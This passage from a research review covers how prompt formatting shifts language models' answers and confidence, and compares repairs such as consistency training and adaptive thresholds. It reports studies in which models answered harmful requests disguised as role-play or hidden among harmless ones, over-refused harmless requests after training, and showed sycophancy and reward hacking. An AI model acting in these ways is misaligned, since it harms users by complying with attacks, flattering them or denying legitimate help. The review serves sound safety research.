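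On 80 true-or-false questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent answers to 10% and GPT-4o to 6%. Two human participants were inconsistent on 0% and 1%. A third was inconsistent on 16%, but also on 24% when the same format appeared eight times, so lapses of attention probably explain this participant's inconsistency. The models always produced their most likely next token, so random sampling does not explain their inconsistency.

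A simple classifier could identify the format with over 99% accuracy from four numbers summarising the representation in Llama's last layer. This alone is harmless, since a model needs to represent a prompt's format to copy it. But the further apart two formats moved the representation, the more often the answers differed. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.31 to −0.64, depending on the task, and was strongest in the middle layers. Kang and colleagues conclude that formatting changes the representation, which then changes the answer. Correlations can't establish this, because changing more details of the format could affect the representation and the answer separately.

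In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Gemma 2 2B on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They overwrote the model's internal state at every layer with its state for the same question without the suggestion. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. That increase is partly built into the method, because overwriting every layer nearly deletes the suggestion. Overwriting a single middle layer is a more informative test, and it raised resistance to 65%. A user's opinion is also content, so this is only indirect evidence about formatting.

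A model trained on the same questions in many formats might learn to ignore the format. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama this way, separately for each task. On new questions in the same eight formats, inconsistency fell in 6 of 13 settings, stayed the same in 3 and rose in 4. The largest drop was from 84% to 33%, on science questions with worked examples in the prompt.

They then tested 32 new formats on everyday-knowledge questions. Inconsistency rose from 18% to 21%, while accuracy rose from 76% to 92%. The accuracy gain means little because these questions were in the training set. Even after training on the right answers in eight formats, the model still changed its answer on a fifth of the questions. The training set for this task had only 244 questions, so more data might work better.

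Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, suggest one reason why such training is difficult. They compared the changes to a model's weights that different templates would produce for the same example. For 57% to 64% of the weights, these changes went in opposite directions, and the conflict was strongest in the earliest layers. Their average similarity was still 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so the changes agreed more than the first figure suggests. Using one template per training step worked better than using all of an example's templates at once.

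Confidence partly predicts this instability. In 13 of the 17 settings Kang and colleagues tested, Llama was more likely to give the same answer in all eight formats when its token confidence was higher, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.67.

### Forms that are rare in training

The evidence that rare forms cause the problem is mostly indirect. Researchers have shown that a behaviour learned in one form can weaken in another. A direct test would count how often each form appears in a model's training data and compare the model's performance on common and rare forms.

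In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models to ignore a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". In training, the hint always came before the question. The researchers then moved it, comparing only hints that had been about equally persuasive in both places before training. One method, used on Llama 3.1 8B, removed 82% of the hint's influence when the hint came before the answer options, but 17% when it came after them.

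This explanation also fits Liu's finding that masked filler does more harm than visible filler, because masking creates gaps in position that do not occur in training. Mismatched generalization is based on the same idea.

But rarity probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A missing space after a colon is presumably common in ordinary text, and it can still change a model's answer.

### Probabilities that depend on all the preceding text

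If an answer y has k tokens and follows a text x, its probability is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_k | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}).

The input includes the question, the instruction, the punctuation and any padding. A model is trained to predict the text that follows, and this objective doesn't require it to give an answer the same probability for two versions of the input. For example, the label "Guess:" makes a short answer more likely to follow. The higher probability can be a good prediction of the text even if it is a bad estimate of whether the answer is true.

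The clearest evidence comes from Kim and Kang, who held the answers fixed and found that token confidence in them rose about fivefold from one context to another. Choosing a better scoring context can reduce this shift, but it cannot restore a lost refusal, because in that case the change in probabilities has changed what the model does.

Stated confidence depends on the prompt too. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested five prompt styles on questions about whether one variable directly causes another. Asking a Gemma 4 model to reason step by step lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on three datasets, bringing its stated confidence closer to its overall accuracy. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not consistently improve. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence, stated confidence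 was less stable in models with up to 32 billion parameters than in larger ones.

### Consistency training

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain one. Irpan and colleagues compared two versions. In the output version, the model first answers the plain prompt. Training then makes that answer y more likely after the altered prompt by minimising

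−log p(y | altered prompt).

The other version acts on internal states. It minimises the average squared distance

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h is the state of the model in training and h₀ is its state before training. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end that the two prompts share.

Neither version needs anyone to write the correct response, but both assume that the model already behaves well on the plain prompt. The researchers therefore used only harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered when altered. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. Some alterations asked the model to play a role, which adds content. Others hid the request in a long list of harmless ones, which is closer to padding.

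These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of altered harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful:

| Training | Harmful, ClearHarm: answered | Harmful, WildguardTest: answered | Harmless, XSTest: answered | Harmless, WildJailbreak: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Internal state | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

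Output training stopped most of the attacks, including some kinds absent from the training data, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column. The harmless sets are small (86 and 105 requests) and unusually difficult. The researchers also left out the examples of harmless requests that developers normally add to prevent such refusals, so a real product could refuse fewer harmless requests.

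Training on internal states was much less effective, but it also interfered less with answers to harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues conclude that it had almost no effect on them. For Gemini, the average share of harmless requests answered fell from 93.8% to 88.3%. This drop is within the margin of error, but a real decline can't be ruled out.

The study did not measure calibration. In principle, output training could carry the plain prompt's confidence over to the altered one. Suppose a model answers "Washington" with probability 0.7 after the plain prompt and 0.4 after a padded one. If it trains on many random samples from the plain prompt, 70% of the targets are "Washington", and the loss is lowest when the probability after the padded prompt is also 0.7. Training often enough on a single target per question would instead push the probability towards 1 and could make the model over-confident.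 Irpan and colleagues suspect that output training makes replies less varied, which would be consistent with this risk.

### Consistency training in 2026

Gupta and colleagues found another drawback. On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. This follows from the objective, which rewards ignoring the hint. Models should ignore an extra line break because it is never evidence about the answer, but a user's hint sometimes is. Consistency training is therefore safest when the two prompts have the same content.

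*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. One method kept a model's answer as a training example only if it agreed with the model's answer in a step-by-step format or in JSON, a common layout for structured data. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. If a model behaves badly whatever form the input takes, training it to be consistent can strengthen the bad behaviour.

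Whether training acts on outputs or on internal states also matters over several turns. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user reject Gemma 3 27B's answers for up to 20 turns, which can lead the model to write replies that sound distressed. Output training nearly eliminated such replies. All three methods that act on internal states made them more common than before training and also weakened refusals of harmful requests. This result comes from one model, and repeated rejection changes the content of the input as well as its form, but it is a reason not to assume that a repair for single prompts will work in conversations.

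Most of these methods need a plain version of each altered prompt, which may not exist for a long conversation. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) removes this requirement by matching how often a behaviour occurs across versions of the input. Its method reduced the influence of new kinds of user hints about as much as a standard method did, and largely preserved the model's tendency to mention the hint. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, this method also depended least on the hint's position when applied to Llama. With Gemma, that advantage mostly disappeared once they accounted for the model's tendency to answer D.

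Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a related method that penalises a model for giving different probabilities under different templates. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from new kinds of task. On familiar tasks, the penalty made the two Llama models' probabilities more alike across templates than any other method did, but this advantage disappeared on the new tasks. After every kind of training they tried, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller in stronger models.

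### Training on stated distributions

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) reports more success across wordings, but on a different task. Models had to generate a random number from a stated distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, and counted as calibrated if their probabilities matched that distribution. This differs from matching confidence to accuracy, because a random number has no right answer.

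One experiment compared two kinds of training. The first gives the model the exact probability of each next token. Suppose the possible numbers are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.8, and after a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The second kind uses only numbers drawn at random from the distribution. The two worked about equally well, which supports the idea that a model can learn probabilities from samples alone.

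All the training prompts used one template. The researchers then tested that template and three others on distributions that were not in the training data. One of the others put the parameters in JSON, one added an unrelated sentence about the weather, and one phrased the request as a question. The table gives the error for three of the 12 models, measured as the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the correct ones, where zero is a perfect match.

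| Model | Training | Original wording | JSON | Added sentence | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 4.14 | 2.96 | 4.50 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | Exact probabilities | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 9.18 | 10.14 | 8.38 | 9.39 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Random samples | 0.73 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 2.46 | 2.28 | 2.33 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random samples | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 1.31 |

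For all 12 models and both kinds of training, the worst result after training was better than the best result before it, although the margins of error overlap for the Llama models. The improvement therefore carried over to new wordings, but wording could still affect the error. For Qwen3-1.7B, the ratio of the error on the worst wording to the error on the best rose from about 1.2 before training to 2 afterwards. The padding was only one sentence long, so the test provides little evidence about long inputs.

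Training made some models worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on school problems fell from 62% to 2% after training on exact probabilities, and to 3% after training on samples. Some larger models lost little or nothing. The researchers suggest that training on short answers without reasoning makes models less likely to reason at length. It remains to be tested whether learning to sample from a Poisson distribution makes a model's confidence in factual answers steadier.

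### Thresholds that follow the errors

A system can also keep adjusting its threshold without changing the model. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) studied this for streams of prompts that change over time. Before each answer, the system sets an upper limit on its risk (for instance, one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct option). If the limit is above a cutoff, the system can abstain or ask for a review. Afterwards, it compares the actual risk with the limit and records a violation (err = 1) if the risk was higher, or err = 0 otherwise.

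The limit is a high quantile of past risks, set by a level α_t. The system updates this level after every question:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target violation rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a violation lowers the level by 0.018, which raises the next limit. Each question without a violation raises the level by 0.002, so nine of them cancel out one violation.

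Adding up the updates over T questions gives

average violation rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (Tγ).

The level cannot go far outside 0 to 1, so the right-hand side shrinks as T grows. After 1,000 questions, the violation rate is within 4.6 percentage points of the 10% target. This holds for any sequence of prompts, even if they are not exchangeable.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A 10% target is still met if a tenth of the prompts use a new template and all the violations fall on them, with every one of those prompts a violation. The update also requires the actual risk after every question, including those on which the system abstained. A company can get this if an expert checks every case, but most chatbot users do not report whether an answer was right.

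Opoku and Banahene's method worked as intended when they measured the toxicity of text that GPT-2 wrote from prompts in several orders, including increasingly and decreasingly toxic ones. Just after a shift between groups of prompts, the violation rate was 9.5% with their method and 14.4% with a fixed threshold. On multiple-choice exam questions, the method met its target but was nearly useless. The small model was right 60.5% of the time, but the method's limit on risk was above the cutoff of 0.5 for at least 99.9% of questions, so the system almost never let the model answer. A limit that covers 90% of cases has to cover many of the confident mistakes, which have a risk close to 1.

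The full method also gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. This weighting added very little, and a published method that combines several step sizes did as well or better in most tests. The weights could miss a new template around the same question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* found that similar weights missed social pressure. The update would still respond if the template caused more violations, but the shifts in these experiments were mostly in topic and toxicity, so how quickly it would respond to a change of format is unknown.

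### Which repairs carry over

| Repair | Needs labels from the new form? | Can it restore the ranking of answers? | Results on forms not used in training or fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single temperature | Yes | Rarely | Often a poor fit |
| Pooling answers over paraphrases | No | Yes, in principle | Needs no training |
| Fine-tuning on several formats | No | Possibly | No gain in consistency on 32 new formats |
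| Consistency training on outputs | No, but needs plain prompts | Possibly | Weaker for new hints and positions |
| Training on stated distributions | No | Possibly | Gains survived three new wordings |
| Updating a threshold | Yes, after every question | No | Adapts to new topics; reformatting untested |

Fitting a single temperature to new labels repaired calibration on Bahi's rewired graphs. But neither a temperature nor a moving threshold can do much if a new form makes the model more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Training can change how answers rank by confidence because it changes the model, but the training studies in the table measured consistency, refusals or sampling, not AUROC, which measures that ranking.

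Repairs that change the prompt do not need labels. A majority vote over templates makes answers steadier, and a recap recovers part of the accuracy lost when instructions arrive over several turns, but neither test measured confidence. Pooling answers over paraphrases did improve calibration, so it is the better-tested choice for factual questions when a company cannot label examples of every template in advance. However, it does not restore refusals.
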